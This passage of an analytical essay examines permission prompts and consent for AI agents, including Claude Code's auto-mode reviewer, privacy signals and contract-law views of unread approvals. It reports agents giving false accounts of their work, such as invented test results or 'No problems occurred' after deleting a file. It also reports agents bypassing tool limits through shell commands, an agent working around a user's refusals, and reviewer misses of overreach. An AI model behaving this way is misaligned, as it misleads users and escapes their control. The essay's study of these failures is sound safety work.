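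The damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give some reason to doubt agents' explanations. Of the reports that recorded the agent's response, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% described it giving a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong or could have, so the figures don't show how often agents' explanations are generally false.

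Developers could separate facts the software has checked from the agent's reasons, so that the user knows which part to question. The prompt for the survey folder might show that the script deletes 340 files. Below that, under a separate label, it could give the agent's reason, that the results look out of date.

### More than yes or no

A user who presses "Deny" may object to one command or to the whole idea, and most prompts don't let the user say which. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with them.

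When users refuse a request, they often want the agent to find another way to do the task. For example, if an agent can do the job without a file of passwords, refusing access to the file should not end the task. But the user may have meant that the agent should not try anything that requires their password. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let people choose between these two meanings.

Software can easily offer this choice, but enforcing it is hard. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents could use shell commands to get around limits on their built-in tools. For example, if a rule stopped the file-reading tool from opening a document, an ordinary shell command could still open it. A refusal works better when it applies to the file itself. In YoloFS, a user can answer "deny and do not ask again", and the block then applies to every command. But it still covers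 only one file. To rule out every approach that relies on a password, software would have to recognise the purpose of a step as well as its target.

Other answers would be easier to offer. One interviewee preferred to delete things personally, so "I'll do this myself" would be a useful option. Another had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. An answer such as "yes, but only in this project" would have prevented that. Of the practitioners surveyed, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or what agents can reach. But each extra option takes time to read, so a prompt with six buttons could bring back consent fatigue.

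### The cost of slowing people down

Designs that force people to pay attention also discourage them from approving harmless requests. In another of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' 2013 experiments, a game asked for permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. Making people retype the request cut approvals for full access from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals for the cookie from 57% to 23%. Lengthening a built-in delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of the harmless request about as much as those of the dangerous one. Many people who faced retyping or delays seem to have given up instead of reading more carefully, though each of these groups had only about 30 to 40 people.

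Moving the mouse across the text still added three to four seconds to each prompt after practice, or about two minutes a day for someone who answers 32 prompts. That delay is a smaller problem than the risk that people will switch the prompts off, as many Claude Code users already have. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated requests to run commands outside a sandbox push people to disable the sandbox.

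A typed confirmation before an agent deletes a shared folder might keep people's attention if they see it once a month. If they saw it on every file edit, they would stop paying attention sooner and have a good reason to turn it off. Developers should therefore save it for the few actions where a mistake would do much more harm than the interruption.

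## Letting software decide on the user's behalf

Users have to read even a well-designed prompt, unless software answers it for them. Web browsers have tried this since the early 2000s by acting on preferences that the user sets once, and some AI agents now use a second model to decide which actions to allow.

### Signals that websites could ignore

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a 2002 web standard for publishing websites' privacy policies in a code that software could read. A browser could then compare each policy with the user's settings and block cookies from sites whose policies didn't match. Few sites adopted it, and nobody checked whether the coded policies were true. Internet Explorer, the main browser to use them, also ignored any code it didn't recognise. Google at one point sent the words "This is not a P3P policy!" in place of a policy, and the browser accepted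 its cookies.

Do Not Track, which browsers introduced around 2011, was simpler. The browser attached a short message to each page request to signal that the user did not want to be tracked. No law required websites to comply, and advertisers and privacy groups never agreed on what counted as tracking, so most sites ignored the message. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed anyone's choice. The objection clearly served their interests, but a signal the user never chose to send is weak evidence of what the user wants.

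Global Privacy Control works in almost the same way technically as Do Not Track. Companies could ignore Do Not Track, but Californian regulators treat Global Privacy Control as a binding opt-out, according to Direct Message News' *Global Privacy Control improved on Do Not Track* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires a business that sells or shares personal data to treat such a signal as a valid request to stop. The request covers the browser or device and any profile the business has linked to it, even a profile without a name. The business can't demand more information before complying.

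This solves part of Solove's problem of scale, because one setting reaches every site the person visits, including those whose policies they would never open. It doesn't reach companies that never deal with the person directly. For some of these, California launched a separate tool in January 2026. With one request, residents can ask hundreds of data brokers to delete their data, according to CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). (CalPrivacy is the agency's new short name.)

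From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) notes that the setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure". IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal* reports that browser makers must explain how the signal works but are not liable if a website ignores it.

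On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal rulemaking on amendments that would explicitly name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honour a signal before loading the tracking tools they use to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027, so the browser setting will arrive before these detailed rules for websites are final.

The law's main weakness is that users still have to find the setting and turn it on. Most people leave defaults alone, so the benefit may go mostly to people who already take some care to protect their privacy. The regulations also let a business notify users whose signal conflicts with a permission they gave it earlier, which gives the business an excuse to interrupt them again.

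### Europe keeps its banners

An opt-out signal fits European law less well. EU rules require users to actively agree before a website stores most kinds of cookie on their device, whether or not the site sells the data. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study from May that found Global Privacy Control could reduce European consent banners but not eliminate them unless legislators clarified the law.

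In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Article 88b would have required websites to accept consent or refusal sent automatically by the user's browser. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer these signals, and the draft exempted news publishers.

In a position paper, Google called Article 88b a "proven-failed architecture" and asked for its deletion. *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) quotes the paper second-hand. If Google meant Do Not Track, the argument is weak, since that signal failed largely because no law like Article 88b supported it. P3P is a better precedent for Google's case, because it shows that a signal achieves little if nobody checks how websites respond.

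*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, moved to delete the article in June 2026 after intensive lobbying. In September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked for it to be restored. The *Open Letter* from noyb, the privacy group that helped organise the campaign, points out that browsers already send websites their user's preferred language.

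Despite the appeal, the Council left the signal out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that under the Council's position, websites would instead need consent for fewer purposes and users could refuse with one click. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again for the same purpose, rather than the six the Commission had proposed. Someone who regularly visits 50 sites and always refuses could still face 150 requests a year.

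None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cornelißen expects that in February 2027. Parliament could still restore the signal. Under the Council's version, member states would have 24 months after the law took effect to adopt the cookie rules, so Europeans may not see the full benefit before 2029.

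Refusals are easier to automate than agreements. A person can sensibly refuse all sale of their data without knowing who is asking. But the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and a general "yes" from last year can hardly cover a purpose the person has never heard of. AI agents need automated agreement, since an agent that received only refusals would never finish a task.

### Predicting what a user would allow

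A system might learn from a user's earlier answers and approve new requests that the user would probably have approved. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well this works for access to data. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers.)

Researchers asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant asked to share certain data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. Participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could allow or refuse the request just that once. In a quarter of the scenarios, the researchers added data that the task didn't need.

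To predict the answers, the researchers gave a language model a short description of each person, including their age range and attitude to privacy, along with some of their earlier decisions. They also used collaborative filtering, the technique film services use to recommend what similar viewers liked, and gave the model the filter's most confident predictions as extra evidence.

The combined system matched 85.1% of 7,563 decisions. It wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. These rates imply roughly the following counts:

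| | System allowed | System refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant allowed | 4,468 | 776 | 5,244 |
| Participant refused | 352 | 1,967 | 2,319 |

A wrong refusal may hold up a task until the user steps in, but a wrong approval discloses something the user wanted to keep private, and they can't take it back. About 7% of the system's approvals were wrong.

Overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because approving everything would have matched 69.3% of the decisions. With no record of a person's earlier answers, the system was 66.9% accurate, although it caught most of the refusals, all of which blanket approval would have missed. Answers from one to four earlier scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

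A developer could let the system decide only when it is confident. At a strict setting, it decided 25.9% of requests and got 94.4% of those right. If an agent made 32 requests a day, the system would decide about eight, leave 24 to the user, and make a mistake roughly every other day.

These figures cover only decisions that people were willing to automate, because Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. When the data was necessary for the task, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%. More than half the time, they wanted the assistant to ask again.

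The system's predictions were also most accurate when the stakes were lowest. It was right every time about sharing hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Most of its mistakes about payment details were needless refusals. These are safer than sharing data against the user's wishes, but a user who has to correct them will soon be answering prompts again.

### What past approvals record

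Accuracy in this study means agreement with what people chose, and people often chose badly, so a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes. Participants shared 38% of the unnecessary data that they had recognised as unnecessary, and 78% of the unnecessary data that they mistakenly thought was needed.

The participants were probably also more careful than real users. Their session took about 18 minutes, began with questions about privacy, and included a warning with every permission decision. A product would learn from people who are busy working, many of whom no longer read the prompts.

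Suppose a programmer would refuse one request in ten if they read them all. They read the first 20 requests of the day and refuse two, then approve the next 180 without looking. The record shows 198 approvals out of 200. A system that reproduced this record exactly would score 100% for accuracy, but it would approve 18 actions that the programmer would have refused if they had read the requests.

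Something similar happened in Vance and colleagues' app store experiment, where students who always saw the same warning design ended up accepting almost half of the risky apps, although the risks still concerned them. A system trained on their choices from the last few days would have classified them as unconcerned. The campaign Kill the Cookie Banner claims that up to 90% of people click "yes" on cookie banners, although only about 3% want websites to track them. If the campaign's figures are even roughly right, a predictor trained on banner clicks would accept nearly everything.

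The error could also sustain itself. Once the system approves requests automatically, the user has fewer occasions to refuse one, so the record gains less evidence that might correct the error. A developer could reduce the problem by giving more weight to refusals, since people who click reflexively usually click "Allow", and less weight to approvals that took under a second. Even with both measures, the developer would not know how the user would have answered a request they never read if they had read it.

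### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer, which is a language model separate from the agent, judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it, rather than predicting what the user would click. Anthropic published the design in March 2026. In one of the published examples, a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code that nobody uses any more.

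The agent begins by looking through the project. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions pass without review. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because the programmer can inspect and reverse them with version control. Any action covered by a narrow standing rule passes too. By Anthropic's account, most actions in auto mode never reach the model that does the reviewing, although Michael and Roesner describe auto mode as using a model to decide on all actions.

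The agent then tries to delete a batch of branches from the team's shared server. This does go to the reviewer, as do most other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The reviewer checks the action against more than twenty rules on matters such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation and weakening security. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

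In the example, the reviewer blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion would have been irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It bases this decision on the programmer's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't sway the decision.

A block doesn't normally prompt the user. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the programmer which ones they meant. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

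By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This resembles a "never" rule, except that the developer writes the default.

### Errors in each direction

The reviewer works in two passes. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about the case and may clear it. Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases of overreach show what the second pass changes:

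| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second pass removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets through more than twice as much overreach. The reason for accepting this is clearer over a whole session. In 200 ordinary actions, the first pass alone would wrongly block about 17, close to the limit of 20 at which the prompts return, while the two passes together would wrongly block about one.

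The 17% comes from only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic also collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer treated a single earlier approval of a similar action as a general policy. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

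People also mistakenly treat permission for one thing as permission for another. A dinner guest has permission to be in the house, but not to go through the desk. The guest knows this from long experience. The reviewer deciding on the user's behalf has only a few typed sentences to go on, and the user may not have thought about how far the permission extended when writing them.

These misses also suggest that a prompt would be most useful when the software has established that an action is dangerous but the user's intent is unclear, since only the user can clarify it. A question such as "Did you also want to overwrite the shared history?" would be rare, easy to understand and worth reading. But it is hard to get the reviewer to detect that the intent is unclear, because in these cases it wrongly treated it as clear.

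### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), and the gap persisted at every severity level the company tested.

Besides the differences between people who choose each mode, the comparison is limited because it measures harm only among flagged sessions, and the safety system may have flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful, and the system flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The rates would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, although the modes were equally safe.

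Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out. The bias could also run the other way. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives each session more opportunities for harm, so a comparison per action might favour it even more. Anthropic also supplied the agent, the reviewer, the flagging system and the analysis. The comparison and the experiment in which paid testers missed most of the planted commands together make it likely that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval for coding, but the comparison is poor evidence of how much safer.

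### Context, control and conflicts of interest

Solove doubts that software can make people's privacy choices for them, because those choices depend so much on context. Wu and colleagues' results partly support him. In travel scenarios, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, which held files such as passport scans. For one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, the system was right only 49% of the time.

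Context matters less in some areas than in others. About 85% of participants gave the same answer to every request about entertainment or smart home devices, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Automation could therefore spare people many trivial questions while leaving them most of the difficult ones. *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, as summarised by the IEEE Computer Society, similarly argues that automation may improve take-it-or-leave-it consent, but that the aim should be consent that continues and adapts throughout the relationship.

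Michael and Roesner's main objection to letting a model decide is that users lose control without being able to see how. A fixed rule against payments over $100 has a predictable effect, but a model may judge two similar actions differently, and the user can't know beforehand which one it will allow. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed, 12 enforced permissions predictably, either through ordinary software or by asking the user, but none of those 12 both used formally defined rules and required little effort from users. They want any system that uses a model for these decisions to disclose when and how it does so.

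Auto mode meets part of this demand. Users can print the default rules, change what the reviewer trusts or blocks, and add exceptions. But few people are likely to edit a list of more than twenty rules, and someone who reads them all still won't know how the reviewer will interpret "clean up". A record of what the reviewer allowed and blocked would help more, at least for users who check it after a surprise.

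A vendor that reviews its own agent also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to keep blocks rare. It also chose the balance between 0.4% and 17%. Websites that described their own practices under P3P had a similar conflict, and nobody checked them. Anthropic's agent and reviewer are also both Claude models, so they may misread an instruction in the same way.

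Automated review is at least much easier to check than millions of separate clicks. The same reviewer decides for everyone, so one outside team can test it for all its users. Anthropic has commissioned some such tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found failures that helped Anthropic reduce the reviewer's miss rate on artificial test cases from 12% to 7%. On cases that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of what the earlier version had missed.

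Another commissioned test was less informative about the reviewer, because the agents resisted nearly all the attacks without it. None of 720 attempts to mislead Claude agents with planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off. Independent testers who chose their own cases and published the results without the vendor's approval would provide better evidence than either test.

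### The comparison with real users

Defenders of automated review reply that its critics compare it with a rare kind of user, one who reads every request carefully. Such a person might well do better than a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach, but the realistic alternative is someone on their fortieth prompt of the day or someone who has switched the prompts off. Even a mediocre reviewer is a large improvement over no review, and Anthropic says auto mode is meant for users who have switched the prompts off.

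The reply is persuasive for coding, where most of the dangers are technical and the same for everyone, but weaker for errands. Whether an agent should buy travel insurance or message a neighbour depends on what the user wants, which a reviewer can't work out from a list of dangerous actions. In Yan's study of such tasks, people did not block a larger share of overreach when a model screened requests before they saw them.

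An automated reviewer's mistakes can also affect many more people than a tired user's. One programmer's lapse affects one project, and a colleague may be more alert that day. But if an update makes the reviewer misread a common phrase, it will make the same mistake for every user at once. That is a reason to test each new version before release and to keep sandboxes and backups, which still work when the reviewer is wrong.

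Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This relies on careful reading, which its own testers rarely did. The review is more likely to work if the person sees few other requests that day.

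## What an unread approval authorises

A wedding photographer asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent makes thirty harmless requests, such as to delete a cache and some old installers, and she approves each in under a second. The thirty-first reads "Delete the folder 'archive-2019' (41 GB)?" She clicks "Allow" just as quickly, and the agent erases the only copies of a year's work, including pictures that clients had paid her to keep.

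Nobody tricked or pressured her. The request was short and accurate, and she could have refused it, but she didn't take it in.

### Permission, evidence and responsibility

An approval can make an action permissible, provide evidence of what the user wants, and shift responsibility for the outcome from the developer to the user. An attentive approval does all three at once, which makes it easy to overlook that an unread one may not.

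Inattention does most damage to the click's value as evidence. A "yes" is informative only if the user would have been less likely to say it about an action she didn't want. Suppose that before the agent asks, there is a 90% chance that the photographer wants the archive gone, and that users approve every deletion they do want. After she clicks "Allow", the chance that she wants the deletion is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − catch rate))

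where the catch rate is for deletions she doesn't want.

| How she answers prompts | Catch rate | Chance she wants the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 90% | 98.9% |
| Like the testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 91.2% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 90% |

Approval from a careful reader would cut the risk of an unwanted deletion from 10% to about 1%, but approval from someone like the testers cuts it only to 8.8%.

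How much her failure to read the request weakens the permission is harder to judge. The photographer pressed the button on purpose, knowing that it let the agent do something. Solove describes a dispute in contract law about cases like this. On the "internal" view, consent is a state of mind, and the photographer made no decision about her archive. On the "external" view, consent depends on the visible act, which she performed.

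Her original instruction to free up space already authorised the agent to delete caches and installers, so her first thirty clicks added very little. But the instruction probably didn't cover the archive. An approval therefore matters most when an action goes beyond the instruction, which is also when an unread one is most dangerous.

In practice, responsibility may shift to the user no matter how little attention she paid. Her approval is logged as "approved by user" whether she thought for a minute or not at all, and the developer can cite the entry afterwards.

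### Blanket assent

Lawyers have long had to decide what people agree to when they sign standard forms without reading them. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) quotes and discusses an influential answer that the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave in 1960. Llewellyn accepted that people give "no assent at all" to specific clauses they haven't read. In his view, they agree to the few terms they bargained over and to the general type of deal. They also give "blanket assent" to the remaining terms, as long as those are not "unreasonable or indecent" and do not undercut what the parties bargained for.

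According to Hillman and Rachlinski, American courts mostly follow this approach. They enforce ordinary unread terms but can strike out unconscionable ones, usually where the business obtained agreement unfairly and the term is oppressive. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, adds another test. A term is not part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe the customer would not have signed if they had known about it. Examples include bizarre terms and terms that defeat the purpose of the deal.

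The photographer had thought about the task, which was to free up space. Blanket consent to that task would cover deleting the caches and installers, and probably the archive too if she had another copy. It would hardly cover erasing the only copy, because people usually clear a laptop to make room for their work, and this deletion destroyed it.

The *Restatement* test gives the same result, and software could apply it. If the agent had looked for a backup and found none, it would have had reason to believe that she would refuse if she understood the request, so a one-second "yes" should not have been enough.

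Llewellyn was writing about clauses buried in a long form, whereas the archive had its own prompt, which makes it look more like a term she had specifically agreed to. Because one line is easy to read, it is fair to expect more of her than of someone who signs a 13-page contract. But Llewellyn's distinction depends on what people actually consider, and thirty harmless prompts can hide the next one much as pages of small print hide a clause.

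### Radin's reply

The law professor Margaret Jane Radin does not accept blanket assent as real agreement. In *Of Priors and Disconnects* (2014), she counts it among the "epicycles and kluges" that lawyers use to fit mass-market forms into contract theory. Enforcing a contract is a form of state coercion, usually justified on the grounds that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange. Radin thinks many standard forms stretch this justification too far.

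She accepts that real contracts fit the ideal of agreement to varying degrees and that many come close enough. She mainly objects to clauses that people don't know exist and clauses that leave them with no workable way to seek redress.

Radin was answering Michelle Boardman, another law professor, who thinks that customers do agree to the fine print. In Boardman's view, they know there are terms they haven't read and assume that those terms don't differ much from what they would expect. Radin replies that she knows of no research showing that people generally have this understanding, and that someone would have to investigate it market by market.

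Some evidence supports her view. Hillman and Rachlinski cite a study in which tenants tended to believe their leases were more favourable than they were. Most of the phone users that Wijesekera and colleagues studied would have blocked something their apps had been accessing. Developers of agents could run the same kind of test by showing users a sample of the actions they had approved and asking which ones they would have refused. If users objected to almost none, blanket assent would fairly describe what they had in mind.

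Defenders of form contracts can avoid this question by relying on the external view of consent. In *Consenting to Form Contracts*, Barnett (2002) argues that such contracts are legitimate if consent means outwardly showing an intention to be legally bound, judged objectively, though courts may need to scrutinise some terms. On this view, the photographer's consent depends on how others could reasonably understand the click.

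That helps developers less than it might seem. Radin argues that a "reasonable opportunity to read" means little when firms know customers don't read. Similarly, a developer that has measured a 97% approval rate and suspects many users click by reflex can't easily claim it believed each click was a considered decision.

By Radin's reasoning, the photographer did not agree to lose her archive. Radin would regulate some standard terms outside contract law. The equivalent for agents would be a rule about what they may erase, regardless of what the user approved.

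Ben-Shahar (2014), in *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, a review of Radin's book on boilerplate, objects that getting rid of printed forms doesn't make anyone better informed. A woman who buys a neighbour's bicycle on a handshake also accepts many terms she doesn't know. If a wheel comes off or the neighbour delivers late, legal rules that neither of them has read apply, and these may be more complicated than a printed form.

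Likewise, if the photographer's click doesn't count, some default rule decides what happens to old folders, and she hasn't read that either. Ben-Shahar's point is a good answer to anyone who hopes that ignoring unread approvals would put users back in control, but it doesn't justify treating the click as a decision. It makes the content of the default more important. A default of keeping deleted folders recoverable for a month would have saved the archive.

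### Murky consent

Solove's answer to the consent dilemma is to stop treating consent as either valid or invalid. Most consent to the use of data would count as "murky consent", a weak and limited licence that regulators could overturn. An organisation relying on it would have four duties, which can be applied to the archive:

- **Obtain consent appropriately.** The method must become more rigorous as the risk rises. A posted notice may be enough for a trivial use, while a serious one may need a warning or an enforced pause. The agent used the same prompt for a cache and for a year's work.
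- **Respect reasonable expectations.** The standard is what people could reasonably expect given common norms, whatever this user happened to expect. Few people would expect a request for more space to cost them the only copies of paid work.
- **Be loyal.** The organisation must put the person's interests before its own. The developer gained nothing from the deletion, so it may not have broken this duty. It would have done so if it had kept the thirty needless prompts to protect itself from complaints.
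- **Avoid unreasonable risk.** Solove weighs a risk against its benefit. The photographer could have gained the same 41 GB by moving the archive to an external drive, so erasing it was a large risk for very little.

The click would therefore not authorise the agent to erase the archive, though it might authorise moving the folder to a recoverable bin. This seems better than treating the click as either full permission or none, because it lets people approve minor things casually without risking a serious loss.

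Solove limits his argument to privacy, however, and part of it is hard to apply to agents. He relies on the right to withdraw consent as a safeguard when the original consent was doubtful. A company can stop using someone's data, but withdrawing permission for a deletion does nothing once the files are gone. The nearest equivalent for agents is the ability to undo an action. If a reflexive click authorised only actions the user could fully reverse, it would authorise few, since Waghmare and Sufi rated few actions as fully reversible.

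Solove also wants organisations to remain unsure whether consent will hold up, because uncertainty should make them careful. But uncertainty might instead make a developer ask more often, in the hope that a long record of approvals would impress a regulator. Solove warns that asking about everything trivialises consent, so the duty to obtain consent appropriately should prevent this, but only if regulators enforce it. He would also have regulators work out what is reasonable case by case, whereas an agent has to decide within seconds, and automated reviewers already misjudge what users have authorised.

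### Fewer and wider approvals

A user might avoid some of these doubtful approvals by giving one considered approval at the start. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether asking once respects people less than asking repeatedly. The question arises with biobanks, which may keep tissue samples and health data for decades and use them in studies that nobody has yet planned.

Under specific consent, researchers ask donors about each study separately. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (2022) explains that under broad consent, donors agree once to many future studies, knowing only their general aims, rules and common risks. Dynamic consent keeps donors involved through an app or website, where they can agree to new uses and change earlier answers.

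Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, worry that frequent requests lead to "routinisation", in which people give or refuse consent out of habit. They propose meta consent, in which people choose how researchers will ask them about each type of data or research. To see whether the public could use such a system, they built a smartphone app and invited 1,000 Danish adults to try it, of whom 221 did. Users' preferences depended heavily on who would do the research:

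| Preference | Public research | Private commercial research |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| Ask rarely (broad consent) | 23.5% | 18.6% |
| Ask every time | 29.9% | 62.0% |
| Never allow | 1.4% | 4.1% |

The median user spent only 30 seconds on the page with these and three similar choices. About 89% thought it was important to offer such choices. A single rule for everyone would have gone against the wishes of many of them.

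Users said they understood the options, but Ploug and Holm didn't test whether they did. They also didn't send requests to the people who wanted researchers to ask every time, so their study can't show whether those people would have read the requests. In Yan's experiment with agents, people also preferred "ask" rules and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about.

Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, reject the assumption that more choice always shows more respect. Faced with too many requests, donors may agree to everything without reading, which amounts to blanket consent by default. People also delegate decisions all the time without losing their autonomy, as when they ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant. To delegate, they need to know how the friend will choose and with what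 aims, rather than what they would need to know to choose a dish themselves.

This is a good argument for wider approvals. The photographer could have spent a minute telling the agent to delete anything a program could recreate and to leave her photographs alone. That instruction would have expressed her wishes far better than her 31 clicks did.

But delegation depends on who makes the later decisions. Sheehan and colleagues would leave them to researchers working under research governance, whereas a developer that interprets a user's instructions is often supervising its own product.

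An American law used to require people's consent for each disclosure of a video they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watched for two years. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's objection that people asked about one video are more likely to think about what sharing it would reveal. With blanket consent, they may forget about a film they would rather keep private.

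Wide approvals also go out of date. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, Holm and Ploug describe how a project's methods, purposes and governance can all change after people have agreed to it. People can change their minds too, as 40% of participants interviewed later at an American biobank had done about whether relatives could have access to their samples after their death (*Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data*, 2026). An agent can change much faster than a biobank, because an update may give it new tools overnight while the user's old approval remains in force.

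In *The case against meta-consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2020) accepts that meta consent is permissible but calls it burdensome, and sees no ethical reason for funders to pay for it. This objection is weaker for AI agents, since many products already let users choose which actions require a prompt.

*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) proposes a compromise called "dynamic broad consent". Patients would give one broad approval, then receive regular news of finished and planned studies, and could withdraw from any of them. An agent could similarly combine one approval for a whole job with the cancellable countdown Yan suggests. For the archive, the countdown would have to come before the agent emptied the bin.

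### Who answers for the archive

The photographer's clients will want to know who lost their pictures, and the easy answer is that she did, because she approved the deletion. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reasons to distrust answers like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it.

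One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A prompt that names a script without showing what it will do puts users in a similar position.

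Aircraft autopilots come closer to the photographer's case. Elish explains that, under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is left to blame, although research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly. A developer could defend the archive prompt in the same way. It appeared on time, described the action accurately and waited for an answer, so by that standard only the photographer failed.

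In 2015, Tesla proposed a feature much like a permission prompt. Before a self-driving car changed lanes, the driver would have to "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. Elish observes that the driver would keep all the responsibility.

Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability. Blame does not always fall on the person nearest the accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had studied the causes for months before the accidents became public.

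The photographer has a weaker position than the technicians or the plant operators, because the prompt described what would happen and she could have prevented it by clicking "Deny". But she didn't control the thirty prompts that came before it. The developer chose when the agent would ask, and had data from many users showing how people respond.

A common reply is that people who delegate accept some risk. The photographer used an agent to save herself an afternoon of sorting files, just as someone who hires movers accepts that a plate may break. Approving requests unread can even be the more sensible policy when little is at stake. If she benefits from the time saved, it seems fair that she also bear the ordinary losses, such as having to reinstall a program.

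The reply is less convincing for the archive. Sheehan and colleagues think broad consent respects people's autonomy only if they understand what kind of consent they are giving and how much is at stake. Hillman and Rachlinski point out that people underestimate the risks they take on voluntarily, as drivers do when they overrate their ability to avoid accidents. Solove distinguishes agreeing to become a firefighter, which the law allows, from agreeing to be put at risk by flammable products, which it doesn't. An occasional misjudged deletion is a normal risk of clearing a disk. Permanently erasing a large folder that the software could have kept in a bin looks more like a product defect.

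Delegation also can't explain why people who never chose the agent should bear its risks. An employee may use one because a manager insists. The photographer's clients had no say, and she could not accept the risk for them. She had promised to keep their pictures, so she owes them an apology and perhaps a refund, whatever her click authorised, but that doesn't settle what the developer owes her.

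A better log would make it easier to divide responsibility fairly. If it showed that she answered in 0.8 seconds, after thirty similar requests, an insurer or a court could learn far more from it than from the word "approved".
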